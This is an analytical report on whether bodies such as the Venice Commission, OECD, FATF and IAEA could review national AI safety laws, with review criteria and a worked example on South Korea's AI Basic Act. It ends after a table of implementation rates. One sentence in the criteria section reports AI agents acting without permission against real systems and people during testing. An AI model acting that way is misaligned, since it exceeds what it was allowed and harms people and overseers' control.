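# Could independent international bodies peer-review national AI safety laws?

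## What external review of a law is, and the argument for applying it to AI

Many governments let outsiders review their laws and policies. The Venice Commission, a panel of legal experts, gives opinions on constitutions and statutes. It is attached to the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them wealthy democracies, examine one another's policies on subjects from bribery to foreign aid. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of foreign regulators to review a country's nuclear safety regime. These bodies can only give advice, and the government decides what to do with it.

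Several jurisdictions have now passed laws meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Similar bodies could probably review those laws too, for governments that want the advice, because the procedures exist and many countries have accepted them for decades. The usefulness of such reviews is much less certain. No written standard for AI safety laws has the standing that the IAEA's standards have in nuclear safety, so reviewers would have less to measure a law against. Companies in the United States and China also build most of the most capable models, so a review scheme that both governments stayed out of would miss the laws that matter most.

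### Three kinds of review

External review here means any examination of a country's law or regulator by people outside that country. It comes in three main forms.

An expert opinion is a written assessment of one law by independent specialists. According to the Venice Commission's *Mandate and Founding Documents*, its members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their states. The Commission reviews a particular country's law only on request, which can come from that country's government, Council of Europe bodies, the European Union or some other international organisations. The Council of Europe reports that its Parliamentary Assembly requested a 2018 opinion on Malta's judiciary and police after the killing of the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia.

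Peer review is the examination of one government's law or policy by other governments, usually with a secretariat's help. *Peer Review*, Pagani's paper on the OECD's practice, describes it as a way to help the country under review improve its policies, adopt what has worked elsewhere and move closer to agreed standards. Some reviews are much stricter than others. In the OECD's reviews of foreign aid, the reviewed government submits a self-assessment and has a say in which areas the reviewers focus on. The OECD's stricter anti-bribery reviews are compulsory for every party to its Anti-Bribery Convention, and its working group adopts each report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it (OECD, 2024).

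The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under the procedure in its *Mutual Evaluations*, the FATF president appoints the assessors, and the assessed country has no say in the choice. The assessors rate the country, and only a consensus of the other members can overrule a rating.

A review mission is a visit by foreign experts who compare a country's regulator and legal framework with written safety standards. The best-developed example is the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service. The government first assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. Then 12 to 21 experts, mostly serving regulators from other countries, spend 9 to 15 days reading documents, interviewing officials and visiting regulated sites. They write "recommendations" where the country falls short of the IAEA's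 safety requirements, and "suggestions" where it could better follow the agency's softer guidance. The IAEA also calls this a peer review service, but the experts write the findings themselves and no committee of governments votes on them.

| Who reviews | At whose request | Against what standard | What the public sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion: Venice Commission members, acting as individuals | The state itself, Council of Europe bodies, the EU or certain other international organisations | European standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, plus comparison with other members | The opinion | A follow-up opinion if the state revises the text |
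| Peer review: experts from two countries, then the whole OECD Working Group on Bribery | Nobody's; compulsory for all parties | The Anti-Bribery Convention and a 2021 recommendation | Every report | Follow-up reports, then further measures against a country that fails to act |
| Peer review with ratings: trained assessors whom the FATF appoints | Nobody's; every member takes its turn | 40 Recommendations and 11 tests of results | The report and its ratings | Regular progress reports, up to a public warning |
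| Review mission: foreign regulators and IAEA staff | The government | IAEA Safety Standards | The report, if the government agrees | A second mission, ideally two to four years later, if the government asks |

Reviewing a law is different from inspecting the companies it regulates. An inspector examines what a firm does, as the European Union's AI Office has been able to do since August 2026, when it gained the power to demand access to AI developers' most advanced models. Someone reviewing the EU's law would instead ask whether the Office has enough power and staff, and whether it uses them.

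An audit, in the strict sense, ends in a verdict against a fixed standard. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)* describes the agency's missions as "neither an inspection nor an audit". The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) opens with a notice that the number of recommendations does not measure how safe a country's system is and should not be used to compare countries. The FATF, by contrast, gives grades and puts the burden of proof on the assessed country, so the difference between review and audit is one of degree.

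A certifier attests to third parties that a product or organisation meets a standard, and can withdraw the certificate. Reviewers of laws issue no such certificate. Unlike a court judgment, an expert opinion does not settle a dispute or bind the parties to it.

### Which laws reviewers would read

An AI safety law is a statute or binding regulation meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, above all from the most capable ones. There are few of them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, meaning no company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on a developer to have its models evaluated. In December 2026 the main examples are these:

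- The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and the AI Office has enforced its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.
- California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).
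- Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) noted.

Three of the four are laws of American states, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. That is a problem for IAEA-style review, because the IAEA takes its requests from national governments. The law that binds most American frontier developers today is California's, and it is not obvious that the state could invite reviewers or that the federal government would.

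### Draft, enacted and operating laws

Reviewers can come in at three points in the life of a law, and they need different evidence at each.

Reviewers of a draft law have only its text to judge, but they can compare it with a standard, point out gaps and predict problems while the legislature can still easily change it. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor to the RAISE Act that would require independent, state-licensed audits of developers. Reviewers could say now whether the licensing rules look sound, but not whether the auditors would do good work.

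The Venice Commission reviews both draft and enacted laws. Its *Ongoing opinion requests* include a Hungarian draft law on the "transparency of public life" and an amendment that Hungary had already made to its constitution. Enacted laws require wider reading, because a clause that looks strong may have no effect once a court ruling or another statute limits it. In the first phase of its anti-bribery reviews, the OECD therefore asks governments for related laws, regulations, judicial precedents and the relevant parts of the constitution.

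How well a law works also depends on people, budgets and habits. The standard terms for the difference between a law's text and its operation come from the FATF. "Technical compliance" means that a law contains the provisions the standard requires, and "effectiveness" means that the law achieves its purpose in practice. The FATF once concentrated on technical compliance but now gives most weight to effectiveness because, in its words, "having the laws in the books is not enough". The OECD divides its reviews in a similar way, and in the later phases examiners visit the country and talk to police, magistrates, companies and civil society groups.

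The gap between text and practice is already visible in AI. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the EU's model evaluation unit at 36 staff. In September, Spangler (2026) reported the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, a little over three months before the state's law was due to take effect. A reviewer who read only the statutes would miss both facts, though neither proves that the laws will fail. A fair review of New York's law in operation would have to wait until companies had incidents to report.

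The stages can also overlap within one statute. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and others until August 2028, so reviewers today could see how the rules on general-purpose models work in practice but could assess only the text of the high-risk rules.

### Why governments might want it

The first reason is that harm from AI crosses borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home, because people can use AI products from abroad and be harmed by accidents and misuse that happen there. Each country therefore has a stake in the quality of other countries' laws. The paper cites the IAEA and the FATF as precedents for a body that would set AI standards and perhaps monitor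 compliance.

This reason supports review only up to a point. Ho and colleagues also noted that governments may regulate too little to win a geopolitical contest. A government doing that on purpose doesn't lack advice, and a review it is free to ignore would change its incentives little. Review helps more when a law is weak because its drafters missed something.

The second reason is that many governments outside the leading AI countries have little expertise in frontier AI and no developer at home to learn from. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. About three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than the technology. Some of this reflects political choice, but a competent outsider can quickly spot a missing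 definition.

A serious objection, though, rests on an argument by the analyst Anton Leicht, which Schwab and colleagues discuss. Leicht argues that such countries cannot realistically constrain frontier developers through domestic law and should concentrate on how people and firms deploy AI. If he is right, a reviewer who marked a small country down for lacking duties on model developers would be pushing it toward the wrong policy. The FATF deals with a milder version of this problem by expecting different things of countries that face different risks, and reviewers of AI laws would need to do something similar.

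The third reason is trust between regulators. Suppose a Canadian regulator wants to rely on a safety evaluation that a company underwent in Britain instead of repeating it. The regulator needs some confidence in the British rules, which an outside review could provide. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026), which draws on more than 50 interviews across six places, makes the related claim that independent evaluation is far more valuable when national systems can work together. Fathom is an American nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, so the claim supports its cause, but the reasoning does not depend on who makes it. Reciprocity makes review easier to accept because, as the OECD has explained, every country goes through the same process, so none feels singled out.

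### The argument in five premises

Wanting review does not make it work. For external review of AI safety laws to reduce danger, five things have to be true.

1. There is a standard, and reviewers can judge a law against it. This might fail because AI changes quickly, and Ho and colleagues expected any international body to have trouble writing standards that keep up.
2. The reviewers are independent. The people who understand frontier AI best often work for the companies that the law is supposed to restrain, and reviewers from other governments may go easy on a colleague who will review them next.
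3. The governments that matter agree to be reviewed and give access. A government that sees AI as a strategic race has reasons to refuse, although China did invite an IAEA team with American and Russian members to review its nuclear safety system, as NEI Magazine's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* reported.
4. Governments act on the findings. In IAEA follow-up missions from 2018 to 2022 just under 85 percent of findings were closed, but those still open were often about passing laws and funding regulators, which are probably what an AI review would ask for most.
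5. Acting on the findings makes people safer. A country could adopt every recommendation and be no safer if the standard aims at the wrong dangers, or if the harm comes from a model that a company built under some other country's law.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them. For illustration, if each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

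The premises are not independent. A demanding standard makes the fifth premise more likely but the third less likely, because governments agree more readily to a review that cannot embarrass them. The IAEA carried out 149 missions between 2006 and 2024 and left publication to the host government. The FATF publishes its ratings and can issue public warnings, but its members have agreed to a system in which they take turns being reviewed. Anyone designing a review of AI laws would have to choose how much severity to give up so that governments take part.

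The third premise also matters much more for some reviews than for others. Reviewers of a draft or an enacted law need little beyond the text, which is usually public, and the request can come from someone other than the government, as the Malta case shows. Reviewers of a law in operation depend on the host government for information. New York exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law, and the OECD's rules do not require a country to disclose protected information during a visit. Reviewers working under similar rules might never see the reports that would show whether the RAISE Act was working.

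The last two premises are the hardest to test. Conzelmann's chapter on the OECD, *Peer reviews*, discusses how reviews have domestic effects through learning among governments as well as pressure on them. Critics tend to count policy changes and find few. Counting changes will understate a review's value if it mainly works by teaching officials things they use years later in another bill, but defenders of a review that achieved nothing could give the same explanation.

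## What reviewers would have to assess in an AI safety law

A good AI safety law makes serious harm less likely or less severe, without burdening companies, users or civil liberties more than the country can justify. Nobody can measure that directly, so reviewers would have to split it into criteria. For each one, they would check technical compliance first, then effectiveness.

The effectiveness of an AI safety law is hard to judge because the harms it aims to prevent are rare. In an invented example, a law cuts a country's chance of a catastrophic AI accident from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. The chance of five years without an accident would be about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it, so a clean record would hardly help a reviewer tell a useful law from a useless one. Reviewers therefore need evidence about earlier steps in preventing accidents, such as whether a company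 postponed a release after a risk assessment, or how many days passed before a regulator heard about an incident.

Assessors of money laundering controls can count prosecutions and confiscations. Reviewers of AI safety laws would have fewer results to count because accidents are rare. Nuclear reviewers have the same problem, and they deal with it by checking a country against a written list of what a safe regulatory system needs.

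### The list that nuclear reviewers use

The IAEA published its list in 2000, in a set of requirements called GS-R-1. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), a report by foreign experts who reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, reproduces the main paragraphs of GS-R-1 next to the findings based on them.

Paragraph 2.2 lists eleven things a state must have. Five concern the law and the regulator. The state must have a statutory framework and a regulator that is "effectively independent" of anyone who promotes nuclear technology or runs a nuclear site. The regulator must be responsible for authorisation, inspection and enforcement, have enough power, staff and money, and have no other job that conflicts with safety. The other six cover waste and decommissioning, transport, emergency response, physical protection, compensation for outsiders after an accident,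 and technical infrastructure.

Paragraph 2.4 of the IAEA's GS-R-1 requires the statute to state its safety objectives, specify what it covers and excludes, set up authorisation procedures that reflect the size of the hazard, and create the regulator. Paragraph 2.6 lists fourteen powers that the regulator needs, including powers to make an operator assess its own safety, demand any necessary information "even if this information is proprietary", enter a site at any time, suspend or revoke a licence, and explain its decisions to the public independently. In 2010 the IAEA replaced GS-R-1 with GSR Part 1, which covers much the same material in 36 numbered requirements.

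Most of paragraph 2.6 carries over to AI with little change. An AI regulator also needs the power to demand safety assessments, see confidential documents, enforce its rules and talk to its foreign counterparts. Its equivalent of the power to enter a site is access to a model and to the people who trained it. The five items on the law and the regulator also carry over, as does compensation. AI lawmakers have mostly left compensation to ordinary liability law. California's SB 53, for example, has fines but no compulsory insurance and no fund for people harmed by a model.

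Licensing is the largest item that does not carry over from nuclear regulation to AI. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it runs a reactor, and the regulator's strongest threat is to withdraw it. The EU, California and New York all let a company train and release a frontier model without a licence, so their regulators have none to revoke. A reviewer could not fairly mark those laws down for this, because governments disagree about whether AI developers should need licences.

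The items on waste, transport and decommissioning also do not apply to AI, though the problem of controlling dangerous material partly remains. A state can count, guard and track nuclear material because it is physical. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. GS-R-1 has no item that covers this kind of copying and release. It also assumes that the hazard is inside the country whose law reviewers are assessing, which is false for most countries that use frontier models.

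The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) fills some of these gaps. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and researchers at Chinese institutions wrote most of the report. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, including the governance of open-source models, the permissions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the division of responsibility between companies. The list is a useful supplement but has faults as a tool for judging a law. One indicator combines "resource investment, willingness to govern, and implementation capacity", so two countries could get the same grade when one lacks money and the other lacks the will to govern. The assessments also rely only on public information, which rarely shows whether a rule works.

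### Criteria for an AI law

Scope comes first, because a company outside the law has no duties under it. A reviewer would ask whether the law covers the systems that could cause the harm its drafters had in mind. To answer that, the reviewer would need a list of the models the law covers today and a list of the dangerous ones it misses. Lawmakers usually set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California sets it at 10^26 operations and the EU at 10^25. A developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, which makes the threshold easy to apply, but a model below it can still be dangerous. The World Internet Conference instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute figure, so someone has to decide model by model what counts. New York's RAISE Act also limits its duties to developers with more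 than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so a reviewer would need to ask whether any smaller company has a model that ought to be covered.

Timing matters almost as much as scope. Reviewers would have to check whether a company must assess the danger before it trains a model, before it releases one and while it uses one internally, and whether a bad result obliges it to stop. Product laws tend to apply from release, but problems can start earlier. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. SB 53 covers part of this problem by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic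 risk from internal use. The best evidence would be the risk assessments themselves, compared with the dates of training runs and releases. If every assessment is dated after the decision it should have informed, the duty has had little effect beyond producing documents.

A reviewer would want to know whether the regulator hears of a serious incident soon enough to act. California gives developers 15 days to report one, and New York gives them 72 hours. A shorter deadline isn't always better, since a company that must report within three days may not yet know what happened. The EU's cybersecurity rules address this by requiring an early warning within 24 hours and a final report about a month later.

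The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and, according to Schwab and colleagues' summary, found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. To see whether reporting works in practice, a reviewer could collect incidents that became public through journalists or researchers and check whether the regulator already had a report of them. Many countries would not be ready for this test. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, only about a quarter of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

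The nuclear list is most useful on the regulator's powers, staff, money and independence. A reviewer would ask whether the agency can order a company to change what it does, because many agencies can't. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate models in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their results. The rest of the evidence is outside the statute. A reviewer would want to see the agency's budget, its vacancies, the number of employees who could run a model evaluation themselves, and the rules on who can dismiss its head. The reviewer would also ask whether the agency has to promote the AI industry as well.

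Reviewers would have to assess access to models and documents separately, because a regulator with the power to fine a company may still depend on the company's own account of what its model can do. A regulator learns more from full test results than from a summary, and more still from running its own tests with the safeguards switched off. Reviewers would ask which of these the law allows and whether a company can refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. Their evidence would be the regulator's record of requests, refusals and delays. An empty record would be ambiguous, since companies may have volunteered everything or the regulator may have been afraid to ask.

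Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A reviewer would ask who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the report. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Until 2028, a reviewer could examine only the text of the law. After that, a reviewer could count the audits that found a serious fault and check whether auditors had passed companies that later had an incident.

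Whistleblower protection matters because employees usually know about a danger before the regulator does. Reviewers would have to assess whether employees can report a danger without losing their jobs, and whether they are protected even if the danger isn't yet a breach of the law. SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer in another department who notices something wrong. The number of reports alone is weak evidence of whether the protection works. Reviewers would learn more by interviewing current and former staff away from their managers.

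A reviewer of the sanctions would ask whether breaking the law costs more than obeying it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue line, and far less for the largest companies. If delaying a release by a month costs a company more than $1 million, the fine alone gives it no reason to wait. But publicity, lawsuits and orders to stop can hurt a company more than the fine. The reviewer would therefore look at the orders and fines the regulator has issued and what the companies did afterwards.

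Any compute threshold will go out of date, so the law needs a way to change it. Reviewers would have to assess who can revise the technical definitions, how quickly, and whether anyone must reexamine them on a schedule. A threshold in a regulation is easier to change than one in a statute, which helps the rules keep up with the technology but also makes it easier for a ministry to loosen them without asking the legislature. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, and a reviewer could check whether the legislature acts on the recommendations.

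A strict law is fair if companies can tell from its text whether it covers them, they can challenge orders in court, and the burden on them grows with the danger. GS-R-1 requires nuclear authorisation to be proportionate in the same way. Reviewers would look at court decisions, official guidance and the questions that companies send to the regulator. If many companies ask the same basic question, the law is probably unclear.

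The last criterion is how much the law harms innovation and rights. Reviewers can judge the effect on innovation from compliance spending, withdrawn products and the experience of small firms. A duty to monitor users may make misuse easier to catch but also expose private conversations, while a wide exemption for the police or the army may leave the most intrusive uses outside the law. Companies have good reason to overstate their costs, so a reviewer should prefer records of what they did to forecasts.

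### A worked example: South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it is industrial policy. Seventeen articles support such things as start-ups, data centres and research institutes, while ten concern ethics and trustworthiness (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). One of the ten, Article 32, sets safety duties for the most powerful systems. Several others regulate "high-impact" AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, defines this as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or rights in listed areas such as medical devices, hiring, loans and drinking water.

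Article 32 leaves its threshold to a presidential decree. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) sets out the decree's three tests. A system must have taken at least 10^26 operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose broad and significant risks to life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Park, a law professor in Seoul, led the drafting of a proposed amendment to the act, so he takes part in the debate he describes. The ministry in charge, the Ministry of Science and ICT, explained the figure in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), citing technical progress and regulation abroad, including the American figure of 10^26.

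A company whose system meets all three tests must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and send the ministry the results. The ministry sets the details in a separate notice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft with rules on incident management and reporting deadlines. Article 32 does not require companies to get permission before release, or expressly require them to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce.

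The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, about $20,000, or roughly a fiftieth of New York's maximum for a first violation. Annual revenue of 1 trillion won is one of the triggers that require a foreign company to appoint a representative in Korea, and the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of that amount. According to the law firm BKL, the breaches that can lead to a fine include failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint the representative and ignoring a corrective order. A company that neglects its safety duties would therefore normally get an order first, and pay a fine only if it ignored the order. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes enforcement in the same way and adds that the law carries no criminal penalties.

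According to the US International Trade Administration's guidance *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. The law firm Shin & Kim says corrective orders are also on hold. Until at least January 2027, a company that ignored Article 32 without visibly hurting anyone would probably face no consequences. Reviewers who visited Korea in December 2026 could therefore judge the law's text but would learn little about its enforcement.

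On the other criteria the text gives shorter answers, and most of them raise a further question.

| Criterion | What the Korean law provides | What a reviewer would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Article 32 covers a system's whole life, but in Park's account the act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI | Whether a model that a company uses only in-house is covered |
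| Access | Article 40 provides for fact-finding investigations | How the ministry would examine a model that sits on servers abroad |
| Audits | Article 30 offers support for verification and certification | Whether any frontier developer has asked for either |
| Whistleblowers | No article of its own | Whether Korea's general whistleblower law covers breaches of this act |
| Clarity | Under the draft decree, a company could ask the ministry whether its system is high-impact and get an answer within 30 days, or 60 with an extension | How many companies have asked, and what the ministry told them |

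Korea's record on revising its rules is mixed. The compute threshold for the safety rules is set in the decree, so the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly. Lawmakers also knew the act was unfinished when they passed it. Park quotes the chairman of the judiciary committee telling colleagues that they could fix incomplete parts later by amendment. In May 2026 the ministry proposed changes to the decree to accompany an amended act, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The proposals added job seekers, farmers and others to the groups whose access to AI the state must consider, and created a procedure for confirming which AI products should get priority in public purchasing. Neither would change the compute threshold. Korea can evidently amend its rules quickly, but a reviewer would want to know whether it has done so to improve safety.

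### Where two reviewers of the Korean law would disagree

Reviewers might disagree on whether Article 32 applies to any existing model. Asia News Network reported that in January 2026 the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Park expected a few American models to exceed the compute threshold. He cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both above the Korean threshold. Perhaps the government doubted these estimates or thought the models failed one of the other two tests.

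One competent reviewer could conclude from this that the safety chapter is ineffective, since a law that misses every frontier model protects nobody. Another could answer that larger models are coming and that it makes sense to have the duties ready. The ministry could settle most of this disagreement by listing the models it considered and the criterion each one did not meet. If it excluded a leading model as not risky enough, the reviewers could ask how it measured the risk.

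Reviewers could also disagree about the fine. One who thinks companies respond to money would consider $20,000 too small to matter. Another might reply that the ministry can also order a company to suspend its service, and that a developer with a million Korean users would take that seriously. Both positions are reasonable, and there is no evidence yet to decide between them because the ministry has put ordinary enforcement on hold. Reviewers would learn more from the first orders after the grace period, and from how companies respond to them, than from rereading Article 43.

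Evidence alone would not settle other disagreements. The Ministry of Science and ICT both regulates AI and promotes it, and its minister presented the decree as a step toward making Korea "one of the world's top three AI powers". This is a defect under the nuclear standard GS-R-1, which requires the regulator to be independent of bodies that promote the technology. But that requirement has always been open to interpretation, and the 2007 team accepted Japan's regulator as effectively independent although it sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. A reviewer from a small country might add that too few people understand AI to staff two separate agencies. How much independence is worth giving up for expertise is partly a factual question, but it also depends on how one weighs the risk of missing a danger against the risk of writing a clumsy rule.

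The reviewers would probably argue longest about whom the law should protect. Park gives the example of a firm that builds hiring software and a company that uses it to choose among job applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, both the builder and the employer have duties toward the applicant. The Korean ministry's guidelines treat the employer as a "user", so the builder must protect the employer, and the applicant gets little direct protection. Under the Korean act, companies "shall endeavor" to assess the effect of high-impact AI on people's fundamental rights, but they face no order or fine if they don't. The ministry's guidance on business duties makes companies' duties less clear by recommending that they consider affected people anyway.

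Park calls this a basic misunderstanding of risk regulation, comparable to an environmental law that protects only the factory's customers. His criticism is persuasive on safety, since an AI system can injure people who never signed a contract. But the ministry wanted to spare businesses across the economy from new duties, and some of them, such as makers of digital medical products, already answer to a specialised regulator. Two reviewers could accept every fact in Park's account and still disagree about whether the lighter burden justifies the gap in protection.

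Korean opinion divides in the same way. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that civil society groups called the draft rules "virtually non-existent", while industry said they would hinder competitiveness. Groups such as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy had wanted the act to ban some uses of AI outright, as the EU does, but it contains no such bans. It also exempts AI for national defence and security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, criticised the act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry not to make outside certification compulsory.

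Reviewers could be more useful by estimating the effects of each choice than by picking one of these sides, which would make their review easy to dismiss. They could estimate, for example, how many hospitals and employers would take on duties if the ministry counted them as operators, what that would cost them, and how many patients and job applicants would gain protection. The National Assembly would still have to decide whether the protection was worth the cost.

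## Expert opinions on draft laws: the Venice Commission

The Venice Commission has advised governments on their constitutions and laws since 1990. Antonio La Pergola, Italy's minister for European affairs, proposed it as communist rule in eastern Europe was ending, and much of its early work was with countries writing their first democratic constitutions. Craig (2017), in *Transnational Constitution-Making*, compares its work to fire prevention. The Commission can criticise a law before parliament passes it, while the European Court of Human Rights deals with a bad law after it has hurt someone. Reviewing draft AI safety laws would be the same kind of work, so the Commission's record is useful evidence on whether governments agree to such reviews and act on them.

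### Who sits on the Commission and who can ask

Each member state appoints one member for a renewable four-year term. Most are law professors, senior judges, or current or former members of parliament. The current president, Marta Cartabia, once headed Italy's Constitutional Court. A secretariat in Strasbourg does the background research and much of the drafting.

The fullest account of the Commission's work is *Evaluation of the European Commission for Democracy through Law (Venice Commission)* (Malan, Guasp Teschendorff and colleagues, 2022), by a consultancy that the Council of Europe hired. It put the membership at 62 states, 15 of them outside the Council of Europe, including South Korea, Canada, Brazil, Israel and the United States. The United States has since decided to leave.

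The evaluators counted 682 opinions between 1995 and October 2021, most on eastern European countries. Member states requested about 70 percent, and Council of Europe bodies, mostly the Parliamentary Assembly, about 26 percent. The EU asked only four times. The evaluators think the EU prefers that the state make the request, because governments are more willing to follow advice they asked for themselves. Interviewees told the evaluators that the Commission had never turned down a request.

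As Craig points out, a state's request is in practice a request from the party in power, though opposition parties have sometimes had one made through the speaker of parliament. Constitutional courts can ask for a brief on comparative and international law while a case is pending. A member state can also ask about another state's law. If the two states disagree about the request, the Commission passes the question to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's governments. In principle, a government worried about a neighbour's AI law could ask the Commission about it, but if the neighbour objected, its officials would give the review little help.

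### One opinion from request to follow-up

The Commission's 2018 opinion on Malta is a good example of the procedure. The Parliamentary Assembly requested an opinion after the murder of Daphne Caruana Galizia, and Malta's justice minister, Owen Bonnici, sent a separate request at about the same time, according to the case studies in the Council of Europe's *Appendix D* (2022). Neither request named a particular law, so the reviewers had to decide what to examine. They concentrated on the courts and prosecutors, parliament, and the prime minister's office and civil service.

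The Commission's president chooses the rapporteurs, the members who prepare an opinion. The opinion on Malta had five, and Craig says four to six is normal. Each rapporteur usually writes a separate report without working directly with the others, using legal texts that the secretariat has had translated into English or French. A secretariat official then combines the reports into a draft, and the group amends it until everyone agrees.

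The rapporteurs normally spend a few days in the country. They question officials about the points that worry them and meet judges, campaign groups and others who may contradict the official account. The Commission has no right to enter a country without permission, but Craig reports that even governments that didn't ask for the review usually let it in.

Rapporteurs measure the law against treaties, court judgments and non-binding texts such as Council of Europe recommendations, and they compare it with what other countries do. They compared Malta with the United Kingdom because Malta had inherited many British institutions, but conceded that a much smaller state needs different arrangements in some respects. Among other things, they recommended taking the vetting of new judges away from the prime minister and creating an independent director of public prosecutions to reduce the attorney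 general's power. They also wanted members of parliament to have better pay and research staff, to make them less dependent on government jobs.

The Commission holds four plenary sessions a year in Venice. The other members receive the final draft two weeks before the session, and the government concerned usually gets it slightly earlier. A rapporteur presents the draft at the session. The government can then correct facts, dispute the reading of its law or object to a recommendation, and any other member can comment. If the discussion brings up a real problem, the rapporteurs rewrite the passage the same day. The secretariat publishes the opinion after the plenary adopts it, usually the following week.

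An opinion generally takes two to three months. Urgent opinions take between two weeks and a month, and the Commission publishes them before the plenary has seen them. Malan and colleagues counted two urgent opinions in 2019 and ten in 2021, and the Commission has warned that haste could damage its work. When Romania amended its criminal codes, six rapporteurs had so many changes to read that they examined only 11 articles of the criminal code in detail, choosing those that had drawn the most public criticism. Other reviews take much longer. The Parliamentary Assembly asked for an opinion on a Spanish public security law in 2015 and received it in 2021, because the Commission waited for elections and then for Spain's Constitutional Court.

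The Commission's work is cheap by the standards of international organisations. Its whole budget was about €5.8 million in 2021. The evaluators divided the budget by everything the Commission produced, including conferences, and got an average cost per item of between €39,000 and €56,000 from 2016 to 2020. A body that reviewed AI laws in the same way would not need much money, but it would need people who are already in demand elsewhere.

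Since 2022 the Commission has also written follow-up opinions, in which it compares a revised law with its earlier recommendations. Recent ones concern Serbia, Montenegro and Moldova. The secretariat reports to the plenary on how governments responded to older opinions.

### How often governments followed the advice

For the 2022 evaluation, Malan and colleagues interviewed 120 people, ran two surveys and studied five areas of the Commission's work in detail, with visits to Poland and Ukraine and remote interviews in Moldova. They warned that many interviewees worked closely with the Commission and might be too positive about it. Nobody systematically tracked whether the Commission's recommendations were implemented, so the team relied on the Commission's own progress reports.

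| Year | Requested by states: implemented | Requested by Council of Europe bodies: implemented | All opinions: implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 30 |
| 2019 | 4 of 18 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 25 |
| 2020 | 7 of 25 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 33 |
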